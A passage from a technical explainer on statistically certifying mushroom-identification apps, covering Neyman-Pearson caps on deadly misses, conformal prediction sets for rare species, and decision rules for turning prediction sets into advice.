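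Edible specimens don't count towards these totals. Tong, Feng and Li give an example from political science with 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded a mass killing. Their procedure uses half of those 60 for training, which leaves 30. With 30 cases, the lowest cap anyone can certify with 95% confidence is 9.5%. More training data can reduce the other error, according to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), but doesn't reduce the number of specimens needed for the guarantee.

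The specimens also have to be independent. Ten photographs of one death cap are closer to one test than to ten. The developer must fix the number of specimens in advance, because testing more after a failure until the app passes gives it extra chances to pass by luck. The certificate covers only mushrooms like those in the sample, photographed in similar conditions.

Wrong labels can also distort the threshold. If the developer allows no misses, a single field mushroom labelled "destroying angel" can set the threshold, because its danger probability is likely to be the lowest in the sample. The app would then clear very few mushrooms. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the procedure for known rates of labelling error and shows that the original version can be needlessly strict when labels are wrong. Labelling deadly specimens as edible is more dangerous.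 If experts tend to do this with the specimens that look most like edible ones, those specimens never enter the sample, and the certificate will understate the risk.

### Pooling the dangerous species

The 299 specimens can come from many species, which makes the test practical. Testing each of the 49 poisonous species in the 2024 FungiCLEF training data separately at a 1% cap would take 14,651 specimens. Some of these species are so rare that nobody has 299 photographs of them.

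A pooled certificate, however, covers only the average miss rate over the species in the sample. Suppose an app gave 49% of fool's funnels the name of an edible species, as the models in Quesma's test did. If fool's funnels made up 2% of the dangerous specimens and the app missed no other species, its pooled deadly-miss rate would be 0.98%, which would meet a 1% cap.

A sensible compromise is to certify the biggest killers separately and pool the rest. Death caps, destroying angels and funeral bells would each need their own 299 specimens. If the developer wants 95% confidence that all the certificates are correct, each must have a smaller chance δ of being wrong. With ten certificates, δ drops to 0.005 and the requirement rises to 528 specimens per group.

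Tong, Feng and Li also describe how to set different caps for classes of different importance. A developer could set a strict cap for species that destroy the liver or kidneys and a looser one for those that cause only a stomach upset. For species with 20 specimens or fewer, no threshold can certify much, so the app should abstain whenever one of them is a serious possibility.

### What limits the answer rate

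With a certified threshold, the app may rarely give an answer. If the developer allows no misses, the threshold is the lowest danger probability of any dangerous specimen in the sample. One blurred death cap with *p* = 0.00001 could leave the app clearing almost nothing. With 1,000 specimens, the developer can disregard the four lowest, but the answer rate still depends on how well the network separates deadly mushrooms from edible ones.

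Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with an ideal one that would answer every case it gets right before any that it gets wrong. They attribute the shortfall to five causes, each of which has a counterpart in mushroom identification:

- **Missing information:** two species look the same in the photograph, and only another picture could help.
- **A weak network:** a larger or better one would recognise more species.
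- **Poor ranking:** the network is more confident about some wrong answers than about right ones.
- **Too few test examples:** this uncertainty falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many specimens.
- **Practical faults:** training was imperfect, or conditions have changed since the test.

In experiments on CIFAR-100, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most because it changed the ranking, which temperature scaling rarely does. Temperature scaling is still worth doing for a mushroom app if the threshold is calculated from how bad each outcome would be, since that calculation treats *p* as a real probability.

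*Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses Neyman-Pearson theory to design the ranking. It treats abstention as a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well an observation fits two hypotheses, that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. The resulting scores outperformed existing ones on image and language tasks, including when the inputs differed from the training data. But neither this paper nor Rabanser and Papernot's analysis shows which method clears the most edible mushrooms at a fixed deadly-miss rate. Rabanser and Papernot count every error equally and leave unequal weighting as an open problem.

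### A scorecard for two systems

The invented results below come from a test of 1,000 dangerous and 9,000 edible specimens. The upper bounds have 95% confidence.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly misses | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |
| Upper bound on the deadly-miss rate | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| False alarms | 40 of 9,000 (0.4%) | 270 of 9,000 (3.0%) |
| Answer rate | 90% | 70% |
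| Answer rate on dangerous specimens | 96% | 90% |
| Error rate among answers | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Misses on the worst species, the funeral bell | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

System A answers more often and makes far fewer errors when it does, so it would win most ordinary comparisons. System B has a tenth as many deadly misses and is the only one that meets a 1% cap.

If a false alarm costs 1 and an abstention 0.5, System B has the lower total cost in this test whenever a deadly miss costs more than about 68. If only 1% of the photographs in actual use show dangerous mushrooms, that break-even point rises to about 735. Both figures are far below the 100,000 estimated earlier for a deadly miss, so System B is the better choice for a forager.

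The last row of the table is a reason not to release System B as it stands. The system missed 2 of 40 funeral bells, so the upper bound on its miss rate for that species is 15%. The developer could collect several hundred more funeral bells and test again, or stop the app from calling any small brown mushroom on wood edible.

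## Prediction sets and why rare deadly species fall out of them

A certified threshold limits how often an app calls a dangerous mushroom edible, but a verdict alone doesn't identify the dangerous species. A prediction set lists possible species that a user or an expert can check. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, can build such sets from the output of any classifier and guarantees how often they contain the true species. But the standard guarantee holds only on average over all mushrooms, so an app can meet it while leaving the death cap off the list for most death caps.

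### Building the list

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*. The developer needs a trained network, a calibration set of *n* labelled photographs, and α, the highest acceptable chance that a list omits the true species. The procedure has three steps:

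1. Score each calibration photograph as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true species. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
3. For a new photograph, list every species to which the network gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 999 calibration photographs and α = 5%, *q* is the 950th lowest score. Suppose it is 0.96, so the app lists every species with a probability of at least 4%. The classifier gave the meadow mushroom from the earlier examples 90% for field mushroom, 4% for destroying angel and 3% each for death cap and horse mushroom. The app therefore lists "field mushroom, destroying angel" and leaves out the death cap by one percentage point. With α = 1%, *q* is the 990th lowest score. If that is 0.98, the cutoff falls to 2% and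 the app lists all four species.

The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the list contains the true species) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. In the example, the probability lies between 95% and 95.1%.

The guarantee holds however bad the network is, but a bad network produces long lists. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise and each list is a random selection of species, long enough to include the right one 95% of the time.

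### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration photographs and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. Photographs drawn at random from the same stream of users meet this condition. The guarantee can fail if the calibration photographs were taken in Denmark in September and the new one in California in January, because they are not exchangeable.

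The app doesn't know the new photograph's true species, but the photograph's score for that species still has a rank when placed with the 999 calibration scores. Exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to 1,000 equally likely. The score is no higher than *q* exactly when its rank is 950 or lower, which has a probability of 950/1,000. The list includes every species whose score is no higher than *q*, so it contains the true species 95% of the time. Ties can only raise this probability.

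The argument also treats the calibration set as random, so the 95% is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected as well as the mushrooms users might photograph.

### How the average hides the failure

This guarantee is called *marginal coverage*. If species *y* makes up a share *p*(*y*) of all photographs, and the lists include *y* for a share *c*(*y*) of its photographs, then marginal coverage is the sum of *p*(*y*) × *c*(*y*) over all species. Common species dominate the sum. Suppose 1% of photographs show deadly mushrooms, and the lists include the true name for none of these and for 96% of the rest. Marginal coverage is then 0.99 × 96%, or just over 95%, which meets the app's target.

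If deadly mushrooms make up a share π of the photographs, marginal coverage ensures only that at least 1 − α/π of them get a list that includes the correct species. With π = 1%, a developer who relied on marginal coverage to cover 95% of deadly mushrooms would need α = 0.05%. The lists for harmless mushrooms would have to meet the same 99.95% target, and most would probably be too long to use.

Rare species, deadly or not, are the most likely to fall out of prediction sets. A network that has seen few photographs of a species tends to give it low probabilities, while the common species largely determine *q*. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) describes how a common plant can rank so far above a rarer lookalike that the rare one never appears in the set. Users then confirm the common name, and the next network may be trained on their confirmations.

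A species can also fall out of prediction sets because it is hard to recognise. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports very uneven coverage on ImageNet, even though its classes have similar numbers of images. With a 90% target, overall coverage was 89.8%, but the sets included "flamingo" for 99.2% of flamingos and "water jug" for only 50.8% of water jugs.

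Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured the problem on 15 tables of records on topics such as card fraud, vehicle failures and breast cancer screening. Each table had one rare and one common class. They ran seven kinds of classifier on each table, with three ways of handling the classifiers' probabilities and ten random splits of the data. This gave 3,150 runs, all with a 90% target.

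Standard conformal prediction covered the rare class only 30.5% of the time on average. The worst result was 0.8%, for failures of the air-pressure system in Scania trucks, where the common class outnumbered the rare one by 58 to 1. Giving each class its own threshold raised average coverage to 92.2% and coverage for the truck failures to 89.8%. But it also raised the share of cases that got both labels or neither from 12.5% to 38.3%.

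*Adaptive prediction sets*, which use a different score, helped less. They add species, starting with the most probable, until the total probability passes a calibrated limit. In the same benchmark, they covered the rare class 55.6% of the time.

The benchmark has no images of species, and each of its problems has only two classes. It is good evidence that prediction sets can meet a marginal coverage target while often missing a rare class, but weak evidence that separate thresholds would work for a thousand species. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports the same pattern in chemistry, again with two classes and a 90% target. Coverage of the rare class was 64.8% when predicting whether a compound enters the brain, 38.9% for a laboratory measure of toxicity and 4.2% for toxicity in clinical trials.

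### A separate threshold for each species

*Classwise* conformal prediction, a form of *Mondrian* conformal prediction, runs the procedure separately for each species. The death cap's threshold comes only from the death caps in the calibration set, and the app compares a new photograph's death cap score only with that threshold. The rank argument then applies within each species, so at least 1 − α of death caps get a list that includes "death cap", however rarely people photograph them. This is *class-conditional coverage*, and an app that has it for every species also has marginal coverage.

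Setting a separate threshold for each species requires enough photographs of that species. With *n* photographs and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. That position exists only if *n* is at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 photographs for a 90% target, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer photographs, the threshold is infinite and the species appears in every list.

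An app with 98 death caps in its calibration set and a 99% target would list the death cap for every photograph, including one of a chanterelle. This failure is safe, since the app would never omit the death cap when shown a real one, but users would learn nothing from seeing the name.

The minimum of 99 specimens is lower than the 299 needed earlier to certify a 1% cap because the guarantee is weaker. With 99 death caps and a 99% target, the threshold is the highest of their scores. The chance that true coverage is below 99% is then 0.99^99, or 37%, whereas the earlier certificate allows only 5%. With small samples, coverage can fall much further below the target. Ding and colleagues put the chance that coverage is below 80% at about 11% for ten examples and a 90% target.

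Ding, Fermanian and Salmon tried the classwise method on two collections with many rare species. Pl@ntNet-300K has photographs of 1,081 plant species from the Pl@ntNet identification app, and iNaturalist-2018 covers 8,142 species of plants, animals and other organisms. At a 90% target, the average list had 780 species on Pl@ntNet and 7,430 on iNaturalist. Most species had too few calibration photographs to set a threshold, and 105 Pl@ntNet species and 606 iNaturalist species had none at all.

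### Pooling species with similar scores

Several species can share a threshold, so that each threshold is based on more data. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues split the calibration set in two for their *clustered* method. They use the first part to summarise each species' scores by a few percentiles, then group species with similar summaries. They use the second part to set one threshold for each group. If all the species in a group had the same distribution of scores, each would get class-conditional coverage. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only the average over the group.

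The clustered method gives any species with too few photographs to be grouped reliably the ordinary threshold for all species. At a 99% target, this applies to species with fewer than 99 photographs in the data used for grouping. A rare deadly mushroom would therefore get the threshold that tends to leave it out of prediction sets. On Pl@ntNet, with a 90% target, 39.8% of species had coverage of 50% or less under the clustered method, compared with 38.9% under the standard method.

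### Adjusting the score for rarity

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon instead change the score and keep a single threshold. They aim for high *macro-coverage*, the average of the species' coverages, in which a rare species counts as much as a common one. Their *prevalence-adjusted* score divides the probability the network gives a species by that species' share of the training photographs. The app lists every species whose ratio meets the threshold.

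Listing species *y* for photographs that look like *x* raises macro-coverage in proportion to P(*x* | *y*), the probability that a photograph of that species looks like *x*. It also increases the average list length in proportion to P(*x*), the frequency of such photographs. The gain in macro-coverage per unit of added length is therefore proportional to P(*x* | *y*)/P(*x*), which by Bayes' rule equals P(*y* | *x*)/P(*y*), the ratio above. If the network's probabilities were exact, no other method could achieve higher macro-coverage with lists of the same average length.

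The table applies the ratio to the meadow mushroom, using invented shares of the training photographs. The last column adds a danger weight of 10 for deadly species.

| Species | Probability | Share of training photographs | Ratio | Weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom | 90% | 5% | 18 | 18 |
| Destroying angel | 4% | 0.2% | 20 | 200 |
| Death cap | 3% | 1% | 3 | 30 |
| Horse mushroom | 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

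The destroying angel now ranks above the field mushroom. With a cutoff of 10, the ordinary ratio still leaves out the death cap, but the weighted ratio includes it.

### Adding a weight for danger

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon designed the weighted score for conservation. They gave 33 at-risk plant species up to 1,000 times the weight of the others. Higher weights raised coverage for the at-risk species and made the lists slightly longer, with no visible loss of coverage for the other species. The developer of a mushroom classifier could give the extra weight to deadly species instead.

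Dividing by prevalence already favours rare species, so the weights need to be chosen with care. A developer who cares about total harm can set each species' weight to its prevalence multiplied by the harm of omitting it. Prevalence then cancels out, and the app lists a species whenever its probability times that harm exceeds a fixed amount. This is the earlier decision rule applied to one species at a time. A species with a harm of 100 is listed at a twentieth of the probability required for one with a harm of 5.

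Even with these weights, the method guarantees only marginal coverage, because the developer still sets one cutoff using all the calibration photographs together. It doesn't guarantee coverage for the death cap, or even for deadly species as a group. A weight of 1,000 is also too small to put the death cap on the list when the network gives it a probability of one in a billion. One endangered plant with only four examples in Pl@ntNet never appeared in the standard or prevalence-adjusted lists for its own photographs.

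### Blending two thresholds

Another of their methods, *interpolated quantiles*, takes a weighted average of the classwise threshold and the standard one:

threshold for species *y* = τ × (classwise threshold) + (1 − τ) × (standard threshold)

The developer chooses τ between 0, which gives the standard method, and 1, which gives the classwise one. If a species has too few photographs to calculate a classwise threshold, the formula uses the highest possible score, 1, as that threshold.

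Setting τ slightly below 1 makes the lists far shorter. Suppose the standard threshold is 0.9. With τ = 1, a species without enough data enters every list. With τ = 0.99, its threshold is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999, so it enters a list only if the network assigns it a probability of at least 0.1%. Networks assign most species far less than that on most photographs.

The method guarantees marginal coverage of only 1 − 2α. The blended threshold is at least the smaller of the two original thresholds, so the list can omit the true species only if at least one of those thresholds would have excluded it. Each excludes it with probability at most α, so the probability that either does is at most 2α. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon constructed an artificial case in which coverage falls to (1 − α)², close to the guaranteed minimum, but on both real collections coverage stayed above 1 − α.

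The table gives their results at a 90% target. "Poorly covered" species have coverage of 50% or less.

| Method | Pl@ntNet: poorly covered | Pl@ntNet: macro-coverage | Pl@ntNet: average list | iNaturalist: poorly covered | iNaturalist: macro-coverage | iNaturalist: average list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.9% | 52.5% | 1.57 | 5.8% | 84.9% | 10.9 |
| Classwise | 0% | 97.6% | 780 | 0% | 99.2% | 7,430 |
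| Clustered | 39.8% | 51.3% | 1.57 | 5.9% | 84.5% | 8.4 |
| Prevalence-adjusted | 16.7% | 75.5% | 2.57 | 4.2% | 87.5% | 11.3 |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.9 | 24.8% | 67.1% | 2.24 | 3.4% | 89.1% | 16.8 |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.99 | 15.1% | 78.5% | 3.95 | 2.0% | 92.4% | 31.1 |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.999 | 9.8% | 85.6% | 7.58 | 1.0% | 94.7% | 55.8 |

The standard method met its target on Pl@ntNet, with a marginal coverage of 90.7%, but it covered 421 of the 1,081 plants half the time or less. The prevalence-adjusted score reduced that number to 180 with one extra name per list. That is an excellent trade for a plant enthusiast, but 180 poorly covered species would still be far too many for someone about to eat a mushroom if any of them were deadly.

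The results for individual species are unreliable because 69% of species in Pl@ntNet and 90% in iNaturalist have fewer than ten test photographs. If a species has only one, its measured coverage can only be 0 or 100%. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found in *Predicted Class Correction* that on ImageNet, with fewer than about 35 test photographs per class, it was impossible to demonstrate any improvement in the worst class's coverage, even with thresholds chosen using the test labels. Macro-coverage is more reliable because it averages over many species, but it can't show whether prediction sets reliably include a particular deadly species.

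### A guarantee for the weighted average

The prevalence-adjusted score is designed for high macro-coverage but does not guarantee it. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) provides a guarantee for any set of weights that adds up to 1. Its *label-weighted* method gives each species a total weight *w* and divides it equally among that species' *N* calibration photographs. The threshold is the score below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies, after a small correction. The correction reduces α by the largest *w*/*N* among the species with data, because one heavily weighted photograph could move the threshold by itself.

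With equal weights, the lists then have macro-coverage of at least 1 − α. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this on a reduced version of Pl@ntNet with 330 species. At a 95% target for macro-coverage, the average list had 4.4 species with the prevalence-adjusted score, 9.2 with the ordinary score, and 263 with the classwise method.

Another test gave the 33 rarest plants ten times the weight of the others. Standard conformal prediction with the ordinary score reached only 65.6% weighted average coverage, against a target of 90%, while the new method reached 90.1%. Weights based on how dangerous each species is would work the same way, and here the guarantee would account for them.

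The developer still gets an average, now over species instead of photographs. Suppose 49 deadly species share all the weight equally. At a 97% target, the app could omit one of them from every list, because complete failure on one species lowers the average by only about 2 percentage points. At a 99% target, the app could not omit any species entirely, but coverage for one could still be as low as 51% if the other 48 had 100%.

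Scarce data also becomes a problem again when the target is strict. If one of the 49 species has just two calibration photographs, the correction is 1/98, or slightly over 1%. At a 99% target this exceeds α, so every list contains every species. The same happens if species with no calibration photographs have a total weight above α. The developer may lower a species' weight after counting its photographs, which shortens the lists but also removes protection from the species with the least data.

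### Separate thresholds where they matter

These compromises all give equal or nearly equal priority to every species on a long list. A mushroom app needs reliable coverage for a few dozen species and can tolerate gaps among the rest. Mondrian conformal prediction allows this because its groups can be any division of the cases, as Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. A developer could divide the dangerous species as for the earlier certificates, with one group for each of the three biggest killers and a fourth for the others, and put all the edible species in a fifth.

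Each group can also have its own α. With 99% coverage for the dangerous groups and 90% for the edible one, the list would include the death cap for at least 99% of death caps, averaged over possible calibration sets. The edible species would share a threshold based on thousands of photographs, so their names would not fill the lists.

Like the pooled certificate, the fourth group's threshold guarantees coverage only on average, so the app can omit a species every time it is photographed and still reach 99%, provided that species makes up less than 1% of the group's photographs. The developer can move such a species into its own group, where it will enter every list until the calibration set contains 99 photographs of it. This is tolerable for one or two species, but with 30, every list would begin with the same 30 names.

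Lists for harmless mushrooms can also grow. If the death cap's threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.02%, "death cap" will appear on the list for any mushroom to which the network assigns at least that probability of being one. A network that separates death caps from field mushrooms poorly will put both names on many lists.

### Fewer gaps from better networks and more photographs

No method can guarantee coverage for a species that has no calibration photographs, but Octadion and colleagues try to estimate a threshold for such species. The last layer of a network stores a row of numbers for each class, and the network easily confuses classes whose rows are close together. Their method learns from well-documented classes how the right threshold relates to how close a class's row is to the others, then predicts thresholds for the remaining classes.

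On ImageNet, with the average list length held fixed, this raised coverage of the worst class by 5.8 percentage points at a 90% target. Simply grouping classes by the same features did almost as well. At a 99% target the gain was zero, and deadly species need targets at least that strict. Octadion and colleagues also created the missing classes artificially, by deleting the calibration photographs of classes that the network had learned from plenty of examples.

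Changing how a network is trained can help before any calibration begins. In *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data*, Kasa, Lowe and Taylor (2026) trained networks to identify which class appeared twice in a small group of images that also contained an odd one out. With a 90% target on Pl@ntNet, macro-coverage (coverage averaged across species) rose from 56.1% under ordinary training to 67.0%, still 23 percentage points below the target. The average list grew only from 3.1 to 3.4 species.

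Users can help by taking several photographs of the same specimen. An app could average the network's probabilities over the photographs, but thresholds set on single photographs would no longer fit the averages. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon, 2025) instead ranks each photograph's score for each candidate species among that species' calibration scores, then combines the ranks across the photographs.

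In the simplest version, each picture produces its own classwise list, and the final list keeps every species that appears on at least half of them. Majority voting guarantees only 1 − 2α for each species, so the developer builds the individual lists with α/2 instead of α. Fermanian and colleagues shorten the final list further by working out exactly how many of the individual lists should contain the true species.

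The method keeps class-conditional coverage if the new pictures are exchangeable with the calibration photographs of that species, but several pictures of one mushroom may not be. If a young death cap is still enclosed in its veil, the veil hides the same features in every picture, so the prediction sets for three pictures can all omit the death cap.

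## Turning a prediction set into advice

A forager whose app lists "field mushroom, destroying angel" still has to decide whether to eat the mushroom. The simplest safe rule is for the app to say "edible" only if the list contains at least one species and none is dangerous. If every species on the list is dangerous, it says "dangerous". Otherwise it abstains and shows the names.

### Why the rule limits deadly misses

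Suppose the lists have class-conditional coverage of 1 − α for the death cap, so that at most a share α of death caps get a list without "death cap" on it. The app can call a death cap edible only when that name is missing, so

P("edible" | death cap) ≤ P("death cap" not on the list | death cap) ≤ α

The same limit applies to every dangerous species with its own coverage guarantee. At 99% coverage, the app calls at most 1% of destroying angels edible. False alarms have a similar limit, because the app calls a field mushroom dangerous only when "field mushroom" is missing from the list.

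The cap is no stronger than the coverage it relies on, so a pooled threshold or marginal coverage gives no useful cap for a rare species.

Suppose an app lists edible species with a probability of at least 10% and dangerous ones with a probability of at least 0.3%. For one photograph, its classifier gives 99% for field mushroom and 1% for destroying angel. The app lists both, so it abstains.

For a blurred photograph, the classifier assigns 8% to each of twelve edible species and 0.2% to each of twenty dangerous ones. No species reaches its cutoff, so the list is empty. Without the "at least one" condition, the app would say "edible" because the list contains no dangerous species. The cap would still hold, because an empty list counts as one that omits the true species. But an empty list is always wrong, so abstaining on it is an easy way to avoid some of the misses the cap allows.

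Researchers handle empty lists in different ways. Singh and colleagues send them to a human expert. Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) fill them with the most probable diagnosis in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, a study of Parkinson's disease. For the blurred photograph, that method would list an edible species and give the answer "edible". In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) score an action with an empty set as if it had the best possible outcome, a mathematical convention that a mushroom app should not copy.

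### Choosing for the worst case on the list

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general rule. It assumes a risk-averse user who wants the best result that can be promised with probability 1 − α, which financial analysts call the *value at risk*. If this user sees only the list, the best action is the one whose worst outcome across the listed names is least bad. The user knows that the right name is usually on the list but not which one it is, so no better outcome can be promised.

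The table gives the worst loss for each action, with the earlier losses of 100 for a deadly miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for an abstention.

| List | "Edible" | "Dangerous" | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom, horse mushroom | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Field mushroom, destroying angel | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Destroying angel, death cap | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |

Picking the lowest number in each row gives the same advice as the simple rule. If the penalty for abstaining were more than 1, the app would label the mushroom in the middle row dangerous.

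Kiyani and colleagues also design the lists. For a given photograph and coverage level, they find the best result each action achieves with that probability. They choose the action with the highest result and list every label for which it does at least that well. They then vary the coverage between photographs, lowering it where this improves the result most, and use the calibration set to keep the average at 1 − α.

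With this design, a mushroom app answers wherever an error is least likely, whether the error would be calling a dangerous mushroom edible or an edible one dangerous. Saying "edible" uses *p* of the allowed error, saying "dangerous" uses 1 − *p*, and abstaining uses none. Either answer, when right, saves the same 0.5 compared with abstaining. This is Chow's rule applied to the two verdicts, and it stays the same whether a deadly miss is weighted 100 or 100,000.

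The main experiment used chest X-rays in four categories (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four actions. A rule that treated calibrated probabilities as correct and maximised average benefit chose "no action" for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α at 2%, the new method did so for fewer than 10%, and its average benefit was less than 5% lower. On film ratings, with α at 5%, the new method made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users disliked, and average benefit fell by 15%.

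The X-ray result is weaker evidence against cost thresholds than it looks. On the experiment's benefit scale of 0 to 10, testing instead of doing nothing lost 6 points for a healthy patient and gained 8 for a COVID-19 patient. If those were the only two possibilities, "no action" would be the better choice up to a 43% probability of COVID-19. The probability rule neglected patients because the experiment set a low penalty for neglecting them.

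### Losses outside the list

Acting on the worst case within the list ignores what happens when the truth is not on it. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add that possibility. If an action's worst loss is *I* for names on the list and *O* for names off it, its highest possible expected loss is

*I* + α × (*O* − *I*), or just *I* if *O* is smaller

If every species on the list is edible, the answer "edible" has *I* = 0 and *O* = 100, so its expected loss could be as high as 100α. Abstaining has a loss of 0.5, so the app should say "edible" only if α ≤ 0.005, which is *c*/*M*, the same as the plain cost threshold. With ordinary 95% lists, the expected loss could be as high as 5, so the app should never call anything edible.

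With *M* at 100,000, α would have to be five in a million, and setting a separate threshold for each dangerous species at that level needs 199,999 calibration photographs of each. The formula also assumes that coverage holds for each individual photograph, which no method can guarantee in general. Wang and Dobriban use it with marginal coverage and rely on experiments to show that it helps.

A repeat of the X-ray test multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. As α grew, the average loss under Kiyani and colleagues' method rose sharply. The new method almost eliminated the worst mistakes and nearly matched the average loss of the calibrated-probability rule. With these realistic losses, that rule was hard to beat on average loss.

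With α at 5%, the original guarantee allows 500 failures in 10,000 photographs. If the app says "edible" for 1,000 of them, 400 of those answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each piece of advice, so that at most 5% of "edible" answers fail. This is hard to calibrate, because changing the prediction sets also changes which photographs get the answer "edible". The paper's method sets a threshold for each action, and in tests on two real data sets it brought the failure rates for individual actions well below those of earlier methods.

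A forager who has just read "edible" would want this guarantee, but unlike the cap on the deadly-miss rate, it depends on how many of the mushrooms people photograph are dangerous.

### Shaping the list by cost

A developer can also make lists more useful before anyone acts on them. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2024) presents methods for minimising a list's average penalty while still meeting a marginal coverage target. In the simplest case, each label has its own penalty, and a list's penalty is the sum of its labels' penalties. The best method for this case divides each label's probability by its penalty and lists every label whose ratio passes a calibrated threshold. A second method adds labels from most to least probable and counts their penalties, multiplied by an adjustable weight, towards the limit at which the list stops.

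They tested both methods on iNaturalist photographs with a 90% target. The network sorted the photographs into 51 broad taxonomic classes, not species. The penalties were random numbers from 0.25 to 1. The average cost of a list fell from 32.9 with the standard method to 3.9 with the adjustable one and 2.0 with the ratio. The adjustable method also shortened the average list from 17.1 labels to 1.2.

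Those gains are partly due to a weak baseline. The network's top answer was right 90% of the time, so one-name lists would nearly have met the target. The standard lists contained the true class at least about 99% of the time, well above what the test required.

In the ratio method, the penalty counts against putting a species on the list, so deadly species need a very small one. A penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as a danger weight of 100. A developer who took "penalty" to mean "danger" and set it to 100 for destroying angel and 1 for field mushroom would make a lethal mistake, because the method would list the destroying angel only at a probability 100 times higher than it requires for the field mushroom.

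Penalties can also depend on which names appear together on a list. In a skin disease example, a standard list had nine diagnoses, some benign and some malignant, while the list made with this kind of penalty had five, all from a single malignant group. On iNaturalist, penalizing each branch of the taxonomy on a list cut the average number of branches per list from 6.1 to 1.1.

A mushroom app that penalised lists mixing edible and dangerous species would abstain less often. But it could do so by deleting "destroying angel" from the list "field mushroom, destroying angel", and a marginal coverage guarantee would not prevent that. The developer would need to keep separate coverage guarantees for the dangerous species.

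### Bounding the average loss

*Conformal risk control* limits the expected loss directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting that makes the output more or less cautious, such as the highest danger probability at which an app says "edible". For each setting they calculate the average loss *R* on *n* calibration photographs. They then pick the least cautious setting for which

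(*nR* + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ target

The formula treats the next photograph as if it would cause the largest possible loss, *B*. If the calibration photographs and the new one are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new one is at most the target. When the loss is 1 for a list that omits the true label and 0 otherwise, the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

A larger maximum loss requires more calibration photographs. Suppose a deadly miss has a loss of 100, every other outcome has a loss of 0, and the target is 0.05. Even with no misses in the calibration set, the developer needs 100/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05, or at least 1,999 photographs. One miss raises the requirement to 3,999. If a deadly miss has a loss of 100,000, the same target requires 1,999,999 photographs with no misses.

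A target average loss of 0.05 allows one deadly miss in 2,000 photographs of all kinds. If 2.5% of those photographs show dangerous mushrooms, as in the 2023 FungiCLEF test, that is one miss in 50 photographs of dangerous mushrooms, or 2%.

Like conformal coverage, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so it is weaker than the certificates described earlier. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of each gut polyp that a program could fail to mark. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

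The method also requires that the loss never rise as the app becomes more cautious. Assigning a loss of 0.5 to each abstention breaks this condition, and the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum. The standard fix replaces each photograph's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a gentler fix that adjusts only the average loss. The gentler fix's guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit.

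Neither repair helps here. The most cautious app abstains on everything and has a loss of 0.5, so the adjusted average is at least 0.5 at every setting and cannot meet a lower target. It is simpler to control only the loss from deadly misses and report the answer rate beside it.

### When to pay for an expert

An app that abstains can pass the photograph to a mycologist. Singh and colleagues work out the highest price per review at which this beats a cost threshold with no abstention:

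break-even price = [π*M*(*m*₁ − *m*₂) + (1 − π)*F*(*f*₁ − *f*₂)] / *r*

Here π is the share of dangerous specimens, *m*₁ and *f*₁ are the threshold rule's deadly-miss and false-alarm rates, *m*₂ and *f*₂ are the same rates for the app's own answers when it can refer cases, and *r* is the share it refers. The top line is the loss avoided per photograph.

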